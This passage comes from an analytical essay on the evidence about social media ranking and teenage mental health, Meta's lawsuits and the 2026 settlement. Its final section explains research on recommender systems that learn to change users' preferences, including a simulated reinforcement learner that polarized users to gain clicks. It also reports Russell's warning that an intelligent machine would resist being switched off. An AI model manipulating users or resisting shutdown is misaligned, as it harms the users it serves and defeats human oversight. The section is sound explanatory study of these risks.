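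The trials also provide little evidence about ordinary teenagers. In January 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a review by 14 researchers led by Orben. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) reports that they found no experiment that reduced social media use among healthy adolescents. One trial that Haidt and Rausch consider especially important randomly assigned 220 young people either to cut down to an hour a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious than the others, but the participants were aged 17 to 25 and already distressed. Younger teenagers might benefit more if puberty makes them more sensitive, or less if leaving would isolate them from friends who are all online.

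### When Facebook came to campus

A trial that removes one person from a platform cannot show what happens when everyone joins. The best evidence on that question comes from 2004 to 2006, when Facebook opened its site to one group of American colleges after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived at their colleges.

The method is called difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, the share of students with symptoms of depression rises from 20 to 24 per cent at colleges that have just got Facebook, and from 20 to 22 per cent at colleges still waiting for it. The researcher attributes the additional two-point rise at the first group to Facebook. The comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between colleges. It would mislead only if symptoms at the early colleges would have followed a different trend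 even without Facebook. Haidt and Rausch report that symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook reached a campus.

Facebook did not rank posts until 2009, so engagement ranking could not have caused the harm to these students. The harm must have come from something else about having their whole college on one website.

Other researchers have used the spread of high-speed internet in the same way. Studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened where it arrived, mostly among the young and especially among girls and women. These studies test social media only indirectly, because faster internet also brings games, pornography and a reason to stay up late. It can affect employment too. Haidt and Rausch found only one study with the opposite result, covering the United States in 2000–2008, and its researchers thought broadband had improved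 wellbeing by creating jobs.

### What reviewers and a court made of it

In 2023 the National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media was changing adolescent health across the population. Mark Zuckerberg cited the review to the US Senate. Haidt and Rausch point out that the review relied prominently on the meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which used a blended measure.

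DSIT's researchers reached a similar conclusion after assessing seven earlier reviews, only one of which was of high quality. They found a small but consistent correlation between time on social media and poor mental health, and some evidence that the social media use comes first, but they considered knowledge of the causal effect "poor". *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports and found that fewer than 1 per cent of their sources overlapped. With so little overlap, such reports were unlikely to agree.

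The New Mexico court went much further and found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. Twenge testified for the state, as did Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics. Ward estimated that 26 per cent of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media, and that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that would not otherwise exist.

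Figures of this kind are called attributable fractions. The standard formula is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

where p is the share of people exposed and R is how many times likelier the exposed are to be ill. With half of teenagers exposed and R at 1.7, the fraction is 26 per cent. But the formula treats the whole of the extra risk as caused by the exposure. If half of it really comes from family trouble or from depressed teenagers reaching for their phones, R falls to 1.35 and the fraction to 15 per cent. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in a 2023 state survey, but no one can adjust for what a survey did not ask. The estimates also imply that nearly half of New Mexico's children had at least one concern, so the category must include fairly mild ones.

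Three of Meta's experts testified that the studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole. That is sensible for a court, which has to reach a decision, but the size of the effect remains as uncertain as before.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The most quoted line from Meta's internal research, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," comes from a 2019 slide that Frances Haugen's disclosures made public in 2021. Within weeks, Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, explained in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure covered only girls who had said they were already struggling with body image. Of that group, 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said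 it made no difference. If 40 per cent of girls struggled with body image, for example, about 13 per cent of all girls would have said Instagram made it worse. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Raychoudhury also says that the research did not measure causes, and that some of it relied on only 40 teenagers. Facebook added in its notes to the slides that the survey drew on a non-random sample. These points are fair, but they apply equally to the findings that favor the company. Raychoudhury cites girls' answers on loneliness as evidence that Instagram helps. If girls can't tell whether Instagram has damaged their body image, they can't tell whether it has relieved their loneliness either.

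People are much better at reporting what has happened to them than what caused their mood. In a survey led by Arturo Béjar, then a consultant to Instagram, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the past week. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) quotes Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, as calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". That objection is stronger against the body-image slide than against Béjar's figure, because teenagers may misremember which week a message came, but few will be wrong about having received it.

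Meta has also tried to measure problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with sleep, school or relationships. The New Mexico ruling quotes an internal presentation from August 2022, titled "Late Night Use". It reported that over one week, 18.3 per cent of Instagram's teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and 7.4 per cent used the app at times that probably displaced sleep. The figures show that the pattern was common and that the company knew it. Because they are based on behaviour and not diagnoses, they don't show how many of the teenagers were unwell. They also don't show whether Instagram was the cause, since teenagers who can't sleep for other reasons, such as arguments at home, may use their phones at night.

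Meta's *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (2021) responded to press reports about an earlier study of problematic use on Facebook. It said that staff had deliberately made the study as broad as possible to understand the problem. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) responds to the lawsuits by arguing that lawyers have quoted the company's documents selectively, and that teenagers' mental health also depends on academic pressure, school safety, poverty and drugs.

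In an internal project in 2020, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen tested whether Facebook affects users' wellbeing by asking randomly selected people to deactivate it for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports, citing a filing by American school districts, that those who did so felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. Meta ended the work and did not publish it. One employee worried that withholding the results would look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves.

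A Meta spokesman said that the company stopped the project because its method was flawed. According to Fast Company, the flaw was "expectation effects", in which people who believe that Facebook is bad for them feel better for having left. This is a weakness, but every deactivation trial has it, since people know when they have left Facebook. The filing gives the direction of the results but not their size, and the project studied Facebook users in general rather than teenagers, so it adds little to what independent researchers had found by 2020. It does add evidence about the company, which had its own experimental result when, the filing alleges, it told Congress that it could not quantify harm to teenage girls.

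### Small averages and serious harm

An average effect of 0.05 SD could mean that every teenager feels very slightly worse. It could also mean that 5 in 100 are worse off by a full SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to the bottom sixth, while the other 95 are unaffected. A trial that compares only averages cannot distinguish between these cases. A harmed minority would also widen the spread of results, but with 5 per cent affected, the spread would widen by only about 2 per cent. That is too little to detect reliably in a trial with 1,000 people in each group, where the margin of error is about 6 per cent.

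Benefits to some users can also hide harm to others. Among girls who told Meta that they struggled with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, 38 per cent said Instagram made things better, 49 per cent said it made no difference, and the remaining 13 per cent said it made things worse. Raychoudhury cites these figures in Instagram's defence, and they look favourable on average, but in this group getting worse can be fatal. DSIT's researchers treat such cases separately from the average effect on a population, and think sexual exploitation and bullying need urgent attention whatever that average is.

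Haidt and Rausch also argue from averages. They use a wellbeing scale with a mean of 51 and a standard deviation (SD) of 7, where scores below 41 suggest clinical depression. If everyone's score rose by the 0.22 SD that Burnell and colleagues found, the share below 41 would fall by about a third. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the cutoff of 41.

| Gain in wellbeing | Share scoring below 41 | Change |
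|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | |
| 0.05 SD, as in the large trial of 2020 | 7.0% | down 9% |
| 0.09 SD, as in the trial of 2018 | 6.4% | down 16% |
| 0.22 SD, as in the pooled small trials | 5.0% | down 35% |

Even the smallest reduction in the table would be worthwhile. Haidt and Rausch count 39 million American adolescents who use social media, and among them it would mean more than 250,000 fewer below the line. But the table assumes that adolescents would respond as adults did and that everyone would change by the same amount, and nobody has tested either assumption.

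### How much is due to ranking

Almost none of this evidence isolates the effect of the ranked feed. A teenager who quits Instagram also gives up messages, notifications and posts showing classmates at parties, and sleeps more.

Instagram showed posts in chronological order until 2016, so its ranking cannot have started a rise that Haidt places around 2012. YouTube began basing its recommendations on watch time in 2012, but it is the platform that young people complain about least. In a Harris poll that Haidt and Rausch commissioned, 15 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that YouTube had never existed, compared with 34 per cent for Instagram, 43 per cent for Snapchat and 47 per cent for TikTok. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey in which teenagers described much more lost sleep and unfavourable comparison on TikTok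 and Instagram than on YouTube. All of these platforms recommend content by predicted engagement, so the difference may be that people go to YouTube to watch strangers and to Instagram and Snapchat to see, and be seen by, people they know.

Experiments that changed only the ranking have found little effect on mood, though they all tested adults. Turning X's ranking on for seven weeks did not alter users' wellbeing, and neither did the five alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

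Ranking could still make the other causes worse. A pause registers the same way whether it comes from envy or interest, so a girl who pauses over pictures of idealized bodies may see more of them. In an internal survey of 50,590 Instagram users in ten countries, 37 per cent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 per cent of all users. Girls might report this more often even in a chronological feed, but Meta's staff noted in June 2023 that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms."

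The clearest way ranking could harm teenagers is by increasing the time they spend on a platform. In the 2020 election experiments, adults with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram. If teenagers responded similarly, and if harm rose in proportion to time, ranking would account for about a fifth of the harm from time spent. Both conditions are guesses. Notifications also increase time spent. A Meta presentation from May 2020 showed an arrow from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and another from fewer sessions to less time spent.

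Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) objects to blaming design at all. It asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless scroll and recommendations, but where every post shows paint drying. Nobody would be addicted, it argues, so the harm must come from the content. This argument has some force for endless scroll but less for ranking, which chooses the content each person sees and would have nothing to choose between if every post were alike.

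Better tests would remove one feature at a time. DSIT has commissioned month-long pilots with 309 British families to compare a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and removal of the apps altogether. A curfew doesn't change how posts are ranked, so if it helped as much as removal did, lost sleep would be a more likely cause of harm than the ranking. But the pilots rely on interviews and are too small to measure effects on mental health. Orben is also helping to lead a trial in Bradford that reduces teenagers' use, according to the Science Media Centre (2026). Neither project changes how posts are selected for a feed. Only the companies can easily do that for large numbers of teenagers, and they already do it constantly in A/B tests. The DSIT review suggests that regulators explore requiring companies to record users' mood during those tests and share the aggregate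 results.

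## 2021 to 2026: corrections withdrawn and limits imposed by law

Meta began to reduce political content in its feeds in 2021 without a court order, and reversed the policy in 2025. In January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that people did not want "politics and fighting to take over their experience". Facebook began testing a less political feed the next month and expanded the tests that August. In February 2024, Instagram and Threads, Meta's rival to X, stopped recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user changed a setting.

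On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the reversal, saying that the policy had responded to users' feedback but had been "a pretty blunt approach". Meta would again rank political posts from followed accounts much like other posts, using signals such as what people liked and viewed. Zuckerberg said users had begun asking to see this content again. On the same day, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta also announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme.

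Meta said it made both changes because users wanted them, but offered no figures that outsiders could check. People may well have been tired of politics in early 2021 and less so in 2025. But each change was also politically convenient. In 2021 many people blamed Facebook for its part in the Capitol attack, and by 2025 the incoming president had accused it of censorship. The timing suggests a political motive but doesn't prove one.

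Kaplan was right that the policy was blunt. A filter for political posts catches news of a hospital closure along with insults. Facebook's researchers had objected to the reward for provoking people, not to politics. The expanded tests of 2021 reduced that reward by giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Ranking those posts like any others restores the reward. Neither the correction nor its withdrawal was drift, because a few executives decided on each.

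### Laws that bind every platform

Companies cannot withdraw limits imposed by law, and those limits can also apply to their competitors. Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile the user, but not to make that version the default. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed when a user closed the app. In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

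The same act lets the European Commission treat addictive design as a risk that platforms must reduce. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a scheme that gave European users points for watching and liking videos, after the Commission opened a case over it. The Commission also opened broader cases against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram that year. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations broke the law, and said that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. It can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, which can reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover.

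In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform gives anyone under 18 a feed based on the user's own data. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. In California, the trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let the limits on feeds stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The judges thought that whether a feed counts as a company's own speech depends on how that feed works, so individual companies can still bring their own challenges. Until 1 January 2027, California's law covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. From that date, platforms must also work out which users are minors.

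Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required services including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for those that don't. The government said companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably duplicates or long unused. The count does not show how many children opened new accounts, or whether children slept better. The ban leaves the ranking unchanged for everyone else, and a child can still watch YouTube without logging in. But it takes whole school classes off a platform together, which many of the American students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study said they would pay for.

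### Two verdicts in March 2026

Two American juries found against the platforms within a day of each other. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

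Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform. The trial judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July. A $6 million payment would be insignificant to either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand verdicts of that size would cost $6 billion.

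The New Mexico jury considered whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. It was told to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform because they did not know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known them. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance and what Meta should do about it.

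In October, New Mexico won a separate case over privacy and content moderation on Facebook (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### The New Mexico judgment

On 6 August 2026 the New Mexico First Judicial District Court ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal term for an activity that interferes with rights everyone shares. Earlier public nuisance cases in the state had concerned a dance hall, a junk yard and a sewage plant that contaminated the groundwater. Meta suggested comparing its platforms to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop polluting but not to close or stop producing. Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

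On ranking, Biedscheid found that Meta had designed its features to optimize engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and "rabbit hole" users. The judgment cites no experiment for the rabbit-hole finding. Studies of YouTube found little sign of rabbit holes after 2019, though they did not test teenagers on Instagram.

The New Mexico court also heard testimony from Arvind Narayanan, whose account of ranking systems appeared earlier, that Meta could have built its algorithms differently. He said the company could optimize for educational goals or give more weight to safety and wellbeing. It could also ask users more often what they value, rely less on signals of impulse, and measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments. Biedscheid quoted this testimony at length but ordered no change to the algorithms'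 design.

One reason was that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Narayanan's suggestions show the difficulty. A court can check whether Meta sent a notification at midnight, but it has no agreed test for whether Meta has given wellbeing enough weight. Biedscheid refused to appoint a child safety monitor on similar grounds. A factory monitor measures known pollutants against a known limit, but this monitor would have had to decide which harms to measure, set the limits and perhaps tell Meta to make a different product.

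The same decree sets a measurable target for detecting new images of child sexual abuse. Meta must report its detection rate and improve it by at least 5 per cent by the end of the order. A comparable target for the feed could have used Meta's own surveys of how often teenage girls see posts that make them feel worse about their bodies. Meta might dispute such a measure or find ways to improve the number without helping anyone, but a court could at least check whether Meta had met the target.

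Biedscheid's second reason was free speech. He sorted the features by how closely each was tied to content. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations determine how people encounter other users' posts, so an order to change them would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230. Notifications often arrive when the user is not in the app, and Meta itself adds like counts to posts, so he thought he could restrict both.

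This is hard to reconcile with another part of the New Mexico ruling, in which Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim because the claim was about the platform's design, not anyone's posts. He relied partly on a federal appeals decision that treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. If that is right, the First Amendment may still protect recommendations, but Section 230 should not bar the remedy any more than it barred the claim. Biedscheid did not explain in the judgment why he treated the two differently. The federal judges in the California case also reached nearly the opposite result, leaving limits on feeds in place and blocking the rule on like counts. New Mexico's order on like counts may therefore be easier to challenge than Biedscheid supposed.

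The third reason was that Meta was the only company in court. Its competitors use the same features, and Biedscheid thought restricting those features on Meta's platforms alone could threaten the business. In a 2024 survey that the judgment cites, 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 per cent used TikTok, compared with 50 per cent for Instagram and 20 per cent for Facebook. He concluded that changes to features such as infinite scroll had to come from legislators or regulators, who can apply them to the whole industry.

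The factory comparison fits ranking poorly. A chimney filter doesn't change what the factory makes. In a feed, the court itself found that the calculation that selects the posts is also part of what makes it hard for a teenager to stop scrolling. Meta cannot remove that effect without changing the product, so a rule that protects the product also leaves some of the harm in place.

### What the court ordered

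Biedscheid adopted Meta's own proposals on problematic use "in large measure". Meta must stop most notifications to under-18s from 10pm to 7am and during school hours, and hide like counts from them unless a parent agrees otherwise. It must also limit each of them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, but a teenager could spend six hours a night on Instagram for fifteen nights before reaching the limit. Meta's data showed that the heaviest 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. The limit would cut their time by at least 38 per cent. It would not affect someone who spends two and a half hours a day on Instagram and wants to spend only one.

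Judge Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme. The judge reduced it to five years and lowered the amount further because other companies share responsibility. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case.

New users under 18 must see an information screen every day for their first 30 days. The topics Meta can use include rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm. This leaves teenagers to retrain the feed themselves. Shirali's model suggests that retraining takes patience even for people who know exactly what they want. Meta's own research presentation had described teenagers' judgement and foresight as unfinished.

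The New Mexico court did restrict recommendations in one respect, and Meta must now make sure that it never recommends an under-18's account to an adult who is not already connected to it. Internal tests in 2019 had found that 26 per cent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. An engineer can implement the court's rule by filtering out the prohibited accounts before ranking starts, so that the system maximizes the same score as before over a shorter list.

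### The settlement with the other states

Twenty days later Meta settled with nearly all the other states. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had sought about $200 billion in penalties in a trial that began in Oakland on 18 August, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). The settlement came in the trial's second week, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. New Mexico is not part of the settlement.

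*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) gives the maximum payment as $17.1 billion. Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion over ten years, possibly because its list of participants includes Texas. The list in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) omits Texas.

A federal judge approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the approval started a six-month period for the product changes, so Meta has until late February 2027 to make them.

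The table compares the main terms for users under 18 with those of the New Mexico judgment. The last column shows whether a measure changes what the ranking is designed to maximize.

| | New Mexico judgment | Settlement | Changes the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of posts | No order | Teenagers can choose a non-personalized feed, and parents can require it | Yes, for those who switch |
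| Recommended accounts | No under-18s recommended to unconnected adults | Existing limits on suspicious adults continue | No |
| Infinite scroll | No order | No change | No |
| Autoplay | No order | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require this | No |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden by default | No |
| Notifications | Mostly off from 10pm to 7am and in school hours | Mostly off at the same times | No |
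| Time | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, and none from midnight to 6am, unless a parent agrees | No |
| Oversight | Reports to the court twice a year | Independent auditor for five years | No |

Only the optional feed removes the engagement formula. Calvert describes it as chronological, and Meta says teenagers will be able to make it their default and will get periodic reminders about it. Its effect depends on how many teenagers use it. About a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed when the study began, but they were adults. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that parents can impose the feed, which may matter more than teenagers' own choices. Meta has a reason not to promote it eagerly, since the chronological feed reduced the time adults spent on its platforms in the 2020 experiments.

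Hiding like counts may weaken the habit of posting for likes, but likes remain in the ranking formula. A time limit affects the company's incentives only for users who reach it. Suppose three teenagers would spend one hour, two and a half hours and four hours a day on Instagram. If their parents leave the two-hour limit in place, the first loses nothing, the second half an hour and the third two hours. Once the second and third reach the limit, Meta no longer gains by making the feed harder for them to leave. Until then, the same formula chooses posts for all three.

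The settlement also adds a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, which gives what Kleinberg and colleagues call the reflective self a chance to decide whether to continue. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block, so teenagers can still stay up late messaging friends.

### Competition as an obstacle

Meta argues that restricting one app achieves little because teenagers "simply move to another." Under the settlement, Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion unless YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and pay the states a matching sum. Half of the withheld money depends on each company. Bansal and Hendrix name Snap as a third company that would have to accept equivalent duties.

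If the rivals agree, Meta's night block will expand to run from 10pm to 7am, and its commitment to both limits will last ten years instead of five. Its time limit will also change from two hours across Facebook and Instagram together to one hour on each. Someone who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but someone who uses both could still spend two hours in total.

Meta is therefore urging its competitors to accept terms that would cost Meta another $5.3 billion. Either it thinks having them under the same restrictions is worth more than that, or it does not expect them to agree. Calvert thinks the offer may appeal to Google and TikTok as a way to avoid lawsuits from the states, whose attorneys general have said they will pursue other companies. But neither company would have to change its ranking to qualify, so even if both signed, every large platform could keep selecting posts by predicted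 engagement, though within shorter hours.

How far teenagers would move to other apps is uncertain. The American adults who left Facebook for the 2018 experiment did not simply replace it with other sites, but TikTok had far fewer American users then, and a teenager locked out of Instagram at 9pm now has closer substitutes. The settlement could provide better evidence once its limits begin, if rivals have not yet adopted similar limits. It also sets up a research foundation, with which Meta will share the data of users who consent. But the limits, prompts, hidden likes and optional feed may all arrive together, which would make it hard to tell which had an effect.

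Biedscheid applied the argument about competition inconsistently, since the 90-hour cap and the notification limits also bind only Meta and directly reduce use. He may have judged that the company could bear them because it had proposed many of the restrictions itself. If so, the court relied on the defendant to determine which corrections it could bear.

In the United States, each route to changing the ranking itself has met a different obstacle. A court order covers only one company. A state law covers the whole industry but has to survive a First Amendment challenge. A company can agree in a settlement to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose, but it is likely to accept only terms it could tolerate if its rivals refused them. The European Union and Australia have avoided the problem of covering only one company by legislating for the whole industry. The EU can also require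 a company to change its recommender system, as it proposed in its preliminary findings on TikTok.

### Objections to the verdicts and the settlement

Besides disputing the science, Meta told the New Mexico court that many other things harm teenagers in the state. Biedscheid agreed about the other causes but held that they did not excuse Meta. He borrowed a rule from injury law that makes someone who hurts an unusually fragile person responsible for the full harm. The rule settles who must pay but does not show how much of the harm came from Meta, which remains the weakest part of the case.

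Some critics think the cases interfere with speech. Techdirt argues that the harm comes from content rather than design, which, if correct, would bring most of these claims back under Section 230. Calvert lists two related complaints about the settlement, that the states obtained by agreement what "the government could never legislate" and that it amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". On the second view, Meta has negotiated rules it can afford and is now asking the states to impose them on everyone else. The first complaint is too sweeping, because the California law's limits on feeds have so far survived in the federal courts. The second is stronger, because Meta calls the terms a new industry standard and wants its competitors bound by them. Stronger age checks may also reduce adults' privacy and anonymity.

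Others think the settlement requires too little. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jennifer King of Stanford, who notes that it leaves infinite scroll unchanged. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, objects that the agreement relies on parents instead of changing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". The terms support Jain's objection, because a teenager whose parents take no interest will keep the engagement-ranked feed unless he or she chooses to leave it. The time limit will also stay in place, since lifting it requires parental consent.

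Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group founded by people who had worked on platform safety, welcomed the independent auditor but noted that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. This is a serious weakness because most of what outsiders know about how Facebook's ranking affected politics and teenagers comes from documents that an employee leaked or a court made public, and the auditor will have access to the same kind of material. The auditor's recommendations are also non-binding, although Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious failing.

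In New Mexico, Meta must file its compliance reports with the court, where the public can normally read them. The first is due on 31 December 2026, but if Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year order is suspended until the appeal is over.

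## What the case has been used to argue about steering AI systems

Social media feeds have become a standard example in arguments about whether people will be able to control more powerful AI. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell pointed out that a system rewarded for every click could earn clicks by changing what users like, as well as by learning what they like and supplying it. Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes the passage: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." Russell argued that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict, so the system would earn more clicks by making its users more extreme.

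Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains the wider worry behind the example. Stuart Russell thinks nobody can write a reward function that gives every goal and exception the right weight, so a machine that pursues a fixed one will end up acting against people's interests. He also thinks a highly intelligent machine would try to stop people from switching it off. He would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and keep trying to find out.

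Russell's claim about feeds holds only if the system chooses recommendations because they change users' preferences. Causing such a change is not enough, since any newspaper may change its readers' preferences. Whether the system chooses recommendations for this reason depends on how far ahead it optimizes.

### Looking further than the next click

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row. One simulated user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, up to a maximum click rate of 0.75. Suppose each right-wing article raises this user's click rate for left-wing articles by a tenth, a number invented here for illustration.

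If the system shows only left-wing articles, the expected number of clicks is 12. If it first annoys the user with seven right-wing articles, those get less than one click, but the 23 left-wing articles that follow get about 17, for a total of 18.

A ranker that predicts only the next action will never find this plan. At every step it compares a chance of at least 0.4 with a chance of 0.1 and picks the left-wing article. X's formula has the same limit, because it has no term for how a post will change the viewer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that no system can make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually. The usual method for optimizing over many steps is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions.

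A ranker that looks only one step ahead can still do damage. If insults draw immediate comments, it will promote them. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering reinforcement learning partly to reduce clickbait, which attracts clicks but disappoints viewers. They note the irony that this fix would create an incentive for the system to influence users over months, which is harder to detect.

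### The formal versions

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's data that its own outputs cause. A feed can produce such a shift by attracting more people who are easy to predict, or by making its existing users easier to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the shift would improve the system's results but the training method keeps the system from pursuing it. Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the training method can lead the system to start pursuing the shift.

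They studied this with population-based training, in which several copies of a model run side by side and the better performers regularly replace the worse ones. If one copy happens to make its users more predictable, it scores well and stays in the pool, even though no copy learned to plan ahead. A company that retrains its ranker and keeps whatever raises engagement does something similar. Carroll and colleagues think this process could push even a one-step ranker towards long-run manipulation. This is plausible, but company tests usually last days or weeks, so they would mostly select for effects that appear quickly.

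Kasirzadeh and Evans used causal diagrams to separate acceptable influence from what they call user tampering. An ordinary good recommendation leads to a click, which produces a reward. In tampering, the recommendation first changes the user's interests, which then lead to later clicks. They call tampering "learnable" if the system can change those interests and would get more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's interests.

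They then trained a simple reinforcement learning system on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. With the partisan users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying their side. It showed them mainly opposing articles in the second quarter, and articles from their own side in the second half. It did not do this with the centrist, because the simulation gave it no way to change that user. It treated four kinds of user that were not in its training the same way.

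The simulation shows that a standard method can learn to tamper when tampering is possible. It can't show how often real users respond like this, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into it, simplifying what some studies of social media had found. They also tried a much cruder recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stayed with whichever had done best. It got about as many clicks. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, yet repeated training kept producing the same strategy.

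One possible remedy is to penalize a recommender for changing its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Russell and others, tests this in simulation. The researchers train a model on past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then score its recommendations against three sets of preferences. The table shows the scores, and higher is better.

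| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had by then | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those users started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scores well only with people it has already changed, who would have disliked what it shows them before they changed. The penalty removes most of this conflict and lowers the engagement score by about 14 per cent.

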